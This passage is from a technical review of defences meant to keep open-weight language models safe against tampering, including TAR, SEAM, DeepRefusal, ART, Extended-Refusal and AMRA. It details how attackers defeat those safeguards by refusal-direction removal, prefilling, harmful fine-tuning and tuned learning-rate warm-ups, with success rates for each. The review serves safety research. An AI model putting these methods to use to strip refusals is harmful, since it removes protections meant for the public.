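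They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the ordinary chat model, one trained adversarially on the embeddings, and one trained with untargeted LAT. They measured how the activations differed within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then applied singular value decomposition to the differences. This method finds the direction that accounts for the most variation, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, 54% in the ordinary model and 49% in the embedding-trained model. Most of the gap came from the second direction, which accounted for 20% in the LAT model and about 5% in the others.

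They then computed a refusal direction for the ordinary model and each trained version, removed it, and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. They also tried removing directions from a different version of the model.

| Where the removed direction came from | Ordinary model | With embedding-space training | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 20.4% refused | 38.1% refused | 16.9% refused |
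| The ordinary model | 20.4% refused | 24.0% refused | 25.8% refused |
| The LAT model | 10.8% refused | 13.7% refused | 16.9% refused |

When Abbas and colleagues attacked the LAT model with a direction computed from the ordinary model, it refused more often than the ordinary model. When they used a direction computed from the LAT model itself, it refused less often than either of the other models tested. They concluded that LAT makes a model safer against attacks that use another model's direction but more vulnerable to attacks that use its own.

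The second half of that conclusion is clear when LAT is compared with the embedding-trained model, but not when it is compared with the ordinary one. The difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is 18 requests out of 520, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7–20.1% and 16.9–23.9%). It is safer to conclude that LAT gave no protection against an attacker who computes the model's own direction. Anyone who has the weights can do that, so resistance to directions taken from other models does little to protect an open-weight model.

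The bottom row matters more for the cycle of attack and defence because the LAT model's direction was the most damaging one for every version tested, including the ordinary model that had no latent training. LAT seems to produce a cleaner signal, which is easier to estimate from a few requests and to remove. A developer who releases a LAT model may therefore be giving attackers a better tool against the undefended original. Abbas and colleagues tested only one small model, one kind of attack and one form of LAT, so it is unclear whether the targeted version that Sheshadri and colleagues used against jailbreaks has the same effect.

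### The gaps that remain, and attempts to close them

LAT and ReFAT both train a model to withstand changes to its activations. In LAT, the developer limits the size of the changes, chooses the layers and token positions where they apply and, in the targeted form, chooses the harmful answers they should produce. ReFAT removes one direction at a time, always computed by the same method. As with image classifiers, the protection is mostly limited to the kinds of change used in training, and an attacker with the weights can choose others.

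The limits can also come from the training answers. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) finds that they lack variety. Real jailbreaks lead models to comply in many ways, such as through role-play, hypothetical stories or computer code, while LAT trains on a much narrower range of harmful answers. The paper proposes dropping the fixed target answers while keeping the inner search and the outer update.

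*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed LATPC, another follow-up to ReFAT, intended to be more precise and reduce needless refusals. ReFAT removes the refusal direction across all the numbers in the activation vector, while LATPC changes only those whose gap between harmful and harmless requests is most consistent across pairs of requests, on the theory that these matter most for safety.

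The second part, post-aware calibration, runs while the model is in use. A simple classifier at each layer checks whether a request resembles the harmless ones that the model tends to mistake for harmful. If it does, the system shifts the activations just far enough towards those of ordinary harmless requests. On a set of 130 sensitive but harmless requests, this cut refusals from 52.3% to 36.2% on Llama 3 and from 83.1% to 45.0% on Mistral 7B. The calibrated Llama 3 was still much more cautious than the undefended model, which refused 10.0%. Yi and colleagues also report 26.2% for the calibrated Llama 3 in their main comparison, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

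Their comparison included LAT, targeted LAT and ReFAT, so it is a partial outside test of those three. The most effective attack, called the Adaptive Attack, combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens. Despite its name, it predates LATPC and was not designed against a particular defence. The table shows how often it succeeded against Llama 3 on two sets of harmful requests.

| Llama 3 8B | HarmBench requests | AdvBench requests |
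|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| LAT, untargeted | 85.5% | 77.0% |
| LAT, targeted | 12.9% | 67.0% |
| ReFAT | 88.1% | 65.0% |
| LATPC | 13.8% | 63.0% |

On HarmBench, targeted LAT and LATPC appear to nearly solve the problem, while ReFAT appears to do almost nothing. On AdvBench, the best of the same trained models did 13 points better than the undefended one, and the three strongest were within 4 points of one another. A defence that had learned to resist this attack in general would not have gone from 14% to 63% when the requests changed. ReFAT did much better against the other attacks. On HarmBench, for example, PAIR succeeded on 23.9% of requests with ReFAT and 62.4% without it.

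These numbers are also hard to compare across papers. For PAIR against the undefended Llama 3, the figure was 8.9% with the StrongREJECT judge used by Sheshadri and colleagues, 29.9% in the tests by Yu and colleagues, and 62.4% here.

Calibration is meant to make the model refuse less, yet on Llama 3 it cut the success rate of the Adaptive Attack from 67.9% to 13.8%, which accounts for most of LATPC's advantage on HarmBench. It raised the success rate from 10.7% to 26.4% on Mistral 7B and made no difference on Gemma 7B. Calibration is also a separate process that runs alongside the model, so people who download open weights can leave it out, as they can with a filter. Anyone who did so with Llama 3 would have the version on which the attack succeeded 67.9% of the time.

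Yi and colleagues designed LATPC for attackers who can only send prompts, and all five attacks in their comparison change only the text. The LATPC results come from its designers and do not show how well the method would resist direction removal or an attack designed to account for its calibration step. LAT and ReFAT have had more outside scrutiny, including new independent tests of both in 2026.

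None of these methods simulates a change to the weights, which is what harmful fine-tuning makes.

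## Tamper-resistant training

Harmful fine-tuning changes a model through hundreds of small updates, so a developer who wants to train against it has to simulate the whole process. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, August 2024) proposed a method for doing this called TAR, for tampering attack resistance. The developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model and adjusts the original so that the next copy will stay safer under attack.

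They assumed an attacker who has the weights and can run about 500 steps of fine-tuning. Each step updates the weights once, after the model has processed a batch of examples. Someone with far more computing power could train a new model without safeguards, so they saw little point in defending against such an attacker. They did not try to stop jailbreaks.

TAR has two versions. The main one restricts what a model knows about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. Its effect was measured with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that tests expert knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The second version is meant to make ordinary refusals survive fine-tuning.

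### How TAR simulates an attack

In the knowledge version, the developer starts with a simpler safeguard called random mapping. It assigns a random direction to each token and trains the model to point its activations for hazardous text in those directions. On Llama 3 8B, this cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 61.6% on average, so random mapping alone did not make the knowledge hard to recover.

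The next phase has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, the developer scores the copy at several points during that attack and adjusts the original model to improve those scores. The developer then discards the copy and repeats the process on the adjusted model, 750 times in the main experiments.

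An invented example shows what the outer loop adds. Two models have the same accuracy on hazardous questions before anyone attacks them.

| | Before the attack | After 16 steps | After 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Model B | 26% | 27% | 30% |

Ordinary safety training uses only the first column, where the models look equally safe. TAR also uses the later columns, so it favours model B.

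If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, the developer looks for

$$\min_{\theta} \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, measures how unsafe the attacked copy is, averaged over the simulated attackers. The second measures how much of its ordinary ability the original has lost. The two constants $\lambda$ set how much each loss counts.

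Minimising the first loss exactly would mean working out how each weight of the original affects the copy through all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues instead worked out which change to the copy's weights would make the copy safer, and made that change to the original. This approximation treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, although the shift would really vary a little with the starting point.

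The choice of the first loss mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious option, which is the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed. Since the attacker trains the model to predict hazardous text well, the reversed loss rewards the model for predicting it badly. The model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps of the attack, but the loss then fell quickly.

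They did better by rewarding uncertainty, which they measured as entropy. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ of coming next, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

TAR's loss trains the model to keep its predictions for hazardous text close to an even spread over the whole vocabulary, even after the attack. An even spread has the highest possible entropy. With a vocabulary of four tokens, for example, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.17, while four equal probabilities of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so its maximum is 11.76. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

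The second loss protects ordinary ability by training the model to keep predicting harmless text well and by penalising any movement of the activations for that text away from where they were when this phase began. The retain loss for circuit breakers uses the same kind of penalty. Tamper resistance still conflicts with ordinary ability. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised the weight on tamper resistance from 1 to 4, average accuracy on biosecurity questions after the attacks fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but accuracy on general knowledge questions also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

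### The designers' own attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the knowledge version against 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 each for chemical security and cybersecurity. They ran fewer on the last two because they could not find equally good hazardous text that they had not already used to train with TAR. The attacks differed in their data, the size of their updates, the method of computing those updates, and whether they changed all the weights or trained a small set of added ones. The researchers ran each attack for 500 steps, three times with the data in different orders, and averaged the results.

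The table compares TAR with the undefended Llama 3 8B and with RMU, an earlier method for making a model forget hazardous material. General knowledge is the MMLU score, excluding the subjects closest to the restricted one.

| Subject | Model | General knowledge | Hazardous questions before the attacks | Hazardous questions after the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
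| | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | Undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU lost nearly all its effect under fine-tuning, while TAR kept the model's accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions close to random guessing. Training against simulated attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps made the model resistant to real attacks of 500 steps. Longer simulated attacks gave longer protection, so a developer can increase resistance by using more compute in training.

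General-knowledge scores fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. In a smaller test, harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

TAR's designers found it less reliable against attackers who trained a small set of added weights, a very common way to fine-tune that needs little computing, and against some update sizes that the simulated attackers had not used. They tested TAR only against fine-tuning and expected larger models to need much more computing. They also wrote that attackers can eventually get round tamper resistance, and that a developer cannot recall a model after that happens.

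Whenever TAR kept accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was also low. TAR's developers considered this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem, but they acknowledged that an honest user whose training data happened to include some of the restricted material could also end up with a damaged model.

While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found that an attack combining harmless and hazardous text broke earlier versions, so they added an attacker of that kind to the inner loop. This cut accuracy after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. They took this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time. It also suggests that TAR, like adversarial training on images, protects mostly against the kinds of attack in its training set.

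The refusal version was much less effective. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several models in five different ways on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and measured the success rate of HarmBench jailbreaks before and after.

| Llama 3 8B | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
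| Circuit breakers (RR) | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

The middle row shows how fine-tuning affects circuit breakers, which the original tests had left open. Fine-tuning removed their protection completely, and the model then answered more jailbreaks than one with ordinary refusal training. TAR did best after the attacks but still answered almost two-thirds of the requests. Before tampering, it answered about twice as many as the model with ordinary refusal training.

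### The re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues

Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the designers' own tests of two defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024, revised for ICLR 2025). The defences were RepNoise, a 2024 method by Rosati and colleagues that pushes a model's activations for harmful questions towards random noise, and the knowledge version of TAR.

According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper claimed at that time that its defence resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and reported tests against 28 attackers. The RepNoise paper reported that a protected Llama 2 7B still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues broke both defences on the models the designers had released, without using unusual attacks. They used only fine-tuning because both papers had limited their claims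 to it.

The RepNoise test code had fed the harmful examples to the model in the same order every time, so it always produced the same result. Qi and colleagues' first change was to run the same attack five times with the examples in different orders. The published result was within the range they got. But at two of the three update sizes in the original test, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2 after the same attack.

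TAR was also less resistant to attack than first reported when Qi and colleagues reran three attacks from its paper. The paper had reported that two of them failed completely and one partly succeeded, with accuracy on the biosecurity questions reaching about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five runs for each attack was above 60%, close to the original Llama 3 model's score.

A single run, or the average of several, hides this because an attacker can keep the best result and throw away the rest. Suppose an attack recovers the knowledge in only 30% of runs. The chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is

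$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

A defence that stops seven attempts out of ten therefore does little to stop someone who can afford five.

The attacks on both defences also became stronger and more consistent when Qi and colleagues replaced each team's own fine-tuning code with a widely used standard program and kept the intended settings the same. After these attacks, the model protected with RepNoise was as harmful as an unprotected one.

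Qi and colleagues made the attack on TAR reliable by slightly changing how it began, after examining why some of the original attacks had failed. In the first few steps of those attacks, the gradients were enormous, and the resulting updates were so large that they probably wrecked the model before it could learn anything. When the attacker made the first updates much smaller, the gradient spike mostly disappeared and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time.

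This resembles the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in image classifiers, some of which also grew without limit. In both cases, testing with a naive attack measured the attack's instability rather than the model's vulnerability. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar problem in training, when their first choice of loss hindered only the start of the attack. Their entropy loss spread the resistance over all the simulated steps, but much of it still seems to have depended on the early ones.

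One of TAR's experiments fits the explanation that the attacks were damaging the model in general. A version trained without the initial random mapping scored 47.3% on the biosecurity questions before the attacks and an average of 35.5% after them, even though the attacks trained the model on biology.

Qi and colleagues also found signs that the hazardous knowledge remained in the models. They fine-tuned TAR on the harmless text its designers had used to preserve ordinary ability, which should not restore knowledge that had been removed. Its accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely recovered. RepNoise largely lost its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The researchers tried two such sets, one of ordinary questions and answers and one that gave the assistant a new persona and tone.

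An attacker could bypass the first released version of TAR without changing the weights. The standard test presents each WMDP question as plain text and checks which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. Qi and colleagues instead put the questions in Llama 3's chat format and had people and GPT-4o identify the answer in the full reply. Accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45%. The designers released a second version without this weakness, but it refused many harmless biology questions.

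Qi and colleagues also objected to averaging over 28 attackers. Twenty of them used the same biology text with different settings, so the average mostly reflected one attack. Only two used the most effective attack, training a small set of added weights, even though both research teams had found that it largely defeats TAR.

They thought both methods might still make attacks harder in some cases, and that later versions might improve. They advised stating exactly which attacks a defence is meant to withstand, as testing laboratories do for safes. One rating, for example, certifies that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert burglar with common tools, which is useful to know even though a burglar with more time will get in.

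### How the designers replied

Tamirisa and colleagues replied in an appendix to a revised version of their paper. They found that the supposedly harmless instructions used to preserve the TAR model's ordinary abilities contained a good deal of the hazardous material it was meant to forget. After they cleaned the data and trained new models by the same method, they no longer saw the chat-format weakness.

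They confirmed the point about shuffling and traced it to a bug in a standard software library that replaced their chosen random seeds with a default one. The test attacks therefore presented the data in orders that TAR had already seen in training. After they fixed this, the results of 1,000-step attacks varied widely from run to run, but nearly all attacks of up to 500 steps still failed consistently.

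The revised TAR paper therefore claims less. It describes resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, tests 500 by default and reports averages over three runs of each attack. It also reports that TAR's robustness varies against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights. But the revised attacks include only a short version of the learning-rate warm-up that Qi and colleagues had found so effective, so the paper does not show how well TAR resists that attack, even within 500 steps.

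Rosati and colleagues had already said in the RepNoise paper that fine-tuning with large enough updates breaks the defence. Qi and colleagues checked their version of the tests with both teams, and Rosati commented on their manuscript. The disagreement was therefore mostly about how much a paper can claim from the results.

### SEAM, a defence meant to make attacks backfire

TAR is designed to stop an attacker from making progress, while SEAM, a 2025 defence by Wang and colleagues, is designed to make that progress ruin the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav describe how SEAM works in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026).

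Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. SEAM calculates two gradients, one for harmful answers ($\mathbf{g}_h$) and one for harmless text ($\mathbf{g}_b$), and trains the model to make them point in opposite directions by minimising their cosine similarity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = \cos(\mathbf{g}_h, \mathbf{g}_b)$$

Suppose a model has only two weights. After training with SEAM, the gradient of its loss on harmless text is (1, 0) and the gradient of its loss on harmful answers is (−0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine similarity of −0.8. An attacker who takes a step of size 0.1 against the harmful gradient moves the weights by (0.08, −0.06). For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient and the step, so the loss on harmful answers falls by 0.1 while the loss on harmless text rises by 0.08. Over many such steps, the model should become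 useless as it becomes more willing to give harmful answers.

SEAM has two further losses. One pushes the model directly away from the harmful answers, and the other trains it to refuse harmful requests. The refusal loss is also meant to preserve ordinary ability, in place of a loss on harmless text. Wang and colleagues found that it kept the model's activations for harmful requests more stable than the harmless-text loss did.

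### Attacks that skip the fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues argued that TAR and SEAM rest on the doubtful assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something. They therefore tested both defences against direction removal and prefilling the start of the reply. Neither attack involves training, so an attacker would probably try them first.

They trained their own versions of TAR and SEAM on Llama 3.1 8B, using the refusal form of TAR. They tested direction removal by editing one layer at a time at three strengths, which gave 96 edited models, and counted a request as answered if any of the 96 answered it. Every prefilling attack used the same cooperative opening. The HarmBench classifier judged the replies.

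| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Direction removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% or 68% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
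| | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% or 77% | 38% |

Direction removal worked almost as well against SEAM as against the undefended model. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, it raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR.

For direction removal against TAR on HarmBench, the paper reports 33% in its main comparison but 77% in two other tables, for what should be the same search. The higher figure fits the other results better, because those two tables also show five randomly chosen edits reaching 52%, and a search through all 96 could not do worse. The two AdvBench figures, 62% and 68%, differ less. The tables agree on 26% for BeaverTails, so that result for TAR is more reliable.

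Giving the attacker 96 tries makes the attack look stronger than any single edit would be. Kuo and colleagues checked this by first choosing edits on a separate set of requests. Ten edits chosen this way achieved on average 85% of the success rate of all 96. Against SEAM, a single chosen edit reached 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. Against TAR, one edit reached 6% on BeaverTails, barely more than no attack. Distributing one edited copy of a TAR model would therefore have been much less useful to an attacker than the full search suggests.

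TAR's resistance to direction removal varied with the model. On Gemma 3 1B, the attack succeeded on 76% of BeaverTails requests with TAR and 93% without it, while on a small Qwen model it succeeded on 26% with TAR and 70% without. TAR also reduced ordinary ability. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.0% on MMLU undefended, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR, so some of TAR's apparent safety may come from the model being less capable. Kuo and colleagues simulated between 4 and 16 steps of fine-tuning, whereas TAR's designers had simulated 64, so a full-strength TAR might have resisted more, or reduced ability further.

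Even without an attack, TAR also answered 29% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7% for the undefended model. Its designers had seen a similar rise in their refusal version, and Qi and colleagues found that the knowledge version answered some harmful questions that the original Llama 3 would have refused. These results suggest that TAR weakens ordinary refusals while optimizing the model's behaviour after an attack.

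The judge made a large difference again. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails, Kuo and colleagues used a judge built for that dataset, and direction removal succeeded on 83% of requests with TAR and 98% with SEAM. They also tested fine-tuning on a mixture of 10% harmful questions and answers and 90% harmless text, which succeeded on 76.6% of requests for the undefended model, 75.8% for RepNoise, 73.4% for SEAM and 50.4% for TAR. TAR therefore gave some protection against the attack it was built for, while RepNoise and SEAM gave almost none. Success rate is not quite a fair test of SEAM, which is meant to leave the attacker with a useless model, and they did not report how capable the models were after fine-tuning.

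### Why resistance to one route need not carry over to another

TAR and SEAM both change what happens when someone follows the gradient of a harmful loss. Direction removal is a single edit based on averaged activations and does not use such a gradient, so obstacles to fine-tuning do not affect it.

In the two-weight example of SEAM, the harm to ordinary ability comes entirely from the attacker moving against the harmful gradient. An edit in an unrelated direction, such as (0, −0.1), leaves the loss on harmless text unchanged because its dot product with the harmless gradient is zero. The real model behaved similarly. When Kuo and colleagues applied one chosen edit to it, the self-destruction did not start. Its MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%, and its answers to ordinary instructions moved closer to the reference answers.

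Some of TAR's protection carried over to direction removal on Llama, and Kuo and colleagues suggest a reason. After they removed the refusal direction, the activations for harmful and harmless requests remained further apart in the TAR model than in the others. That would leave the model other ways to recognise a harmful request. The evidence is a visualisation of activations from one set of models, so this remains a hypothesis.

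Conversely, a defence that resists activation steering may not resist fine-tuning. Circuit breakers resisted an attack that steered the model's activations, but gave no protection against fine-tuning in the TAR experiments.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a later evaluation of three models, one of which has a self-destructive defence, concludes that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. It points out that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can alter the prompts or activations with much less effort.

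If practical defences can only make tampering onerous, as Casper and colleagues hold, the relevant measure is the effort required by the easiest attack that works. Increasing the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker needs from a few to several hundred helps little if direction removal still takes one edit. A developer could try to block several attacks at once, and Kuo and colleagues propose ART, an addition to TAR and SEAM that simulates direction removal during training. But each addition has to be compatible with the others and preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and TAR alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by about 20 points.

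The attacks by Kuo and colleagues apply most directly to defences that rely on refusal. Removing a direction could not recover hazardous knowledge from a model that had never learned it or had truly forgotten it. SEAM includes a loss meant to remove harmful answers from the model, but a single edit restored most of them on two of the three benchmarks. Kuo and colleagues did not test the knowledge version of TAR, but Qi and colleagues had already recovered much of that model's biosecurity knowledge by training it on harmless text.

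## Defences against direction removal, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, researchers began designing defences specifically against direction removal, which LAT and SEAM had done little to stop. Some, such as ReFAT, train the model to keep refusing after the edit. One changes the form that refusals take. Several are meant to make the attacker's estimate of the direction inaccurate, and the newest is meant to leave no direction to estimate.

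Most of the evidence on these defences comes from their designers. Brugere and colleagues, who built the newest defence, reviewed the earlier papers and found that each had tested its method against at most one form of direction removal.

### Training the model to refuse after the edit

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, proposed a method called DeepRefusal. They argued that ordinary refusal training mostly shapes the first few words of a reply, so a model that doesn't refuse in those words tends to keep answering. When they prefilled replies to 100 harmful requests, longer openings produced more harmful answers.

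In DeepRefusal, the developer computes the refusal direction once, before training, and then trains the model to refuse while the direction is removed at random places. Each layer has a 50% chance of selection, as does each token within a selected layer, so the model loses the direction at about a quarter of all positions. In some training examples, the reply already contains the opening of a harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse from there. Training took about 45 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

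The table shows how often direction removal succeeded on the four models Xie and colleagues tested. They tried removing the direction computed from the original model and, for three of the models, also tried removing the direction recomputed from the defended model.

| Model | Undefended | DeepRefusal, original model's direction | DeepRefusal, its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
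| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.8% | 0.0% | Not reported |

For Mistral, the direction came from a version with extra refusal training. The Llama 2 row is the most informative. The model withstood removal of the direction used in its training, but its direction after training was somewhat different, and removing that one worked on more than a third of requests. Brugere and colleagues pointed to this weakness in defences of this kind.

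The protection also depended heavily on how often the developer removed the direction. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded on 73.5% of requests when both chances were 30% and on 3.3% when both were 50%. (Xie and colleagues report 0.2% elsewhere for what should be the same 50% version.) Raising both chances to 100% stopped the attack completely, but the model refused 49.5% of harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects, up from 28.5% at 50%.

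Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and the attack then succeeded 75.8% of the time. This may reflect a bad training run rather than a flaw in ReFAT's approach, because the variant also lost its resistance to prefilling, which the prefilled training examples should have preserved.

DeepRefusal barely changed MMLU scores, but Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94. DeepRefusal's protection against jailbreak prompts varied by model. With the defence in place, a jailbreak that disguises the request as a coding task succeeded on 0.2% of requests to Llama 3 but 73.5% of requests to Mistral. Harmful fine-tuning was out of scope.

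Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) attacks a copy of the model during training, as TAR does, but simulates direction removal instead of fine-tuning. At each training step, the developer computes a refusal direction for every layer, tries editing one layer at a time, and keeps the edit that most increases the likelihood of harmful answers. As in TAR, the developer then updates the original model with the change that would make the attacked copy safer. A second loss helps preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

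Kuo and colleagues designed ART to work alone or on top of other defences. On Gemma 3 1B, ART alone cut the success rate of direction removal on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%, but it also made the model refuse 11% of ordinary instructions, up from none in the undefended model. Adding ART to SEAM cut the success rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR cut the rate from 76% to 55%.

They also tried ART in their Llama 3.1 8B experiment with the judge built for BeaverTails.

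| Llama 3.1 8B | Direction removal | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.0% | 76.6% |
| ART | 65.0% | 76.8% |
| TAR | 83.0% | 50.4% |
| TAR and ART | 67.0% | 43.0% |

Each defence helped mainly against the attack it simulated, and combining them kept most of both benefits. A model with the combined defence still answered two-thirds of harmful requests after direction removal. Kuo and colleagues concluded that no defence they tested made an attacked model as safe as an unattacked one, and that a lasting defence would have to remove the harmful knowledge.

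### Spreading refusal over a longer reply

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words whatever the request. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. Their method, Extended-Refusal, trains a model to give a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then explain the ethical reasons. If a user asks how to fake an email address, for example, the model describes what email spoofing is before refusing to help.

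The researchers fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o, plus 5,711 ordinary requests with answers. They then removed each model's refusal direction and asked it 550 harmful questions that were not in the training data. The attacker could choose whichever direction reduced refusals most, provided at least 70% of the replies remained coherent.

| Model | Refusals after removal, ordinary version | Refusals after removal, Extended-Refusal | MMLU with Extended-Refusal, before and after removal |
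|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4%, 41.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0%, 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6%, 54.4% |

With Llama Guard 3 as a second judge, the Extended-Refusal figures were between 89% and 95%. The training lowered MMLU scores by about a point. Removing the direction damaged the Extended-Refusal versions of Llama 2 and the smaller Qwen more than the ordinary versions. Abu Shairah and colleagues took this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the models' general abilities. If so, an attacker would have to give up some of the model's usefulness to remove its refusals.

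The paper's explanation for why Extended-Refusal models keep refusing after direction removal is less convincing than the result itself. The explanation relies on the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, which direction removal shrank less in these models. In the 1.5B Qwen model, the distance fell by 13% in the Extended-Refusal version, compared with 38% in the ordinary one. But in Llama 2, the distance after removal was 83 for the ordinary version and 61 for the Extended-Refusal one. The ordinary version still refused far less often, so the distance alone cannot explain the difference in refusals.

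The standard attack may also read the activations at the wrong point. It reads them just before the reply starts, when an ordinary model is about to refuse but one with Extended-Refusal is about to write a neutral overview. The signal to refuse may come later. Brugere and colleagues similarly describe refusal as dispersed across token positions while the test still used the usual estimate. The designers tried no other attack, and they acknowledge that clever prompts might still get past the defence and that some users would find the long refusals tiresome.

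### Misleading the attacker's estimate

Another group of defences keeps the model's refusal mechanism and tries to make the attacker compute the wrong direction. Truong (2026) argued in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* that earlier defences had overlooked how easily an attacker can find the refusal direction. His method, AMRA, edits the weights once, without training.

AMRA changes the parts of each layer that write to the residual stream so that they add a random pattern, which Truong calls an alias, in place of the refusal signal. It then corrects the later parts that read from the stream so that they respond to the alias roughly as they did to the original signal. This should make it harder for an attacker to find a clear refusal direction by averaging activations.

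Truong tested AMRA on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using a refusal score instead of a success rate. Higher scores mean a stronger tendency to refuse, but they are not percentages.

| Model | Refusal score before removal | After removal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 10.0 | 5.7 | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, AMRA | 10.2 | 7.8 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, undefended | 7.1 | −16.0 | 74.1% | 56.2% |
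| Gemma 2 9B, AMRA | 7.2 | −1.3 | 69.3% | 33.6% |

The larger gain came on Gemma, but the edit removed much of the model's ability at school mathematics and still left the refusal score below zero. On Llama the edit did almost no damage, but the undefended model also kept more than half its refusal score after the attack. Arditi and colleagues had almost eliminated refusals on the same model, so Truong's version of the attack may have been weak against it, in which case the test would show little about the defence. Truong also reports the share of harmful requests that each model answered, but the undefended models answered only about 2%, so those figures seem to describe the models before the edit. It is therefore unclear how many harmful answers an attacker would get from an AMRA model.

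An alias is still a pattern that appears when the model is about to refuse, so a more thorough search might find it. Truong lists iterative searches and non-linear detectors as attacks he did not try. He also notes that AMRA makes the refusal signal harder to find without making it stronger, and that it can protect only models whose original weights have never been public, since anyone who already has the unprotected version can edit that instead.

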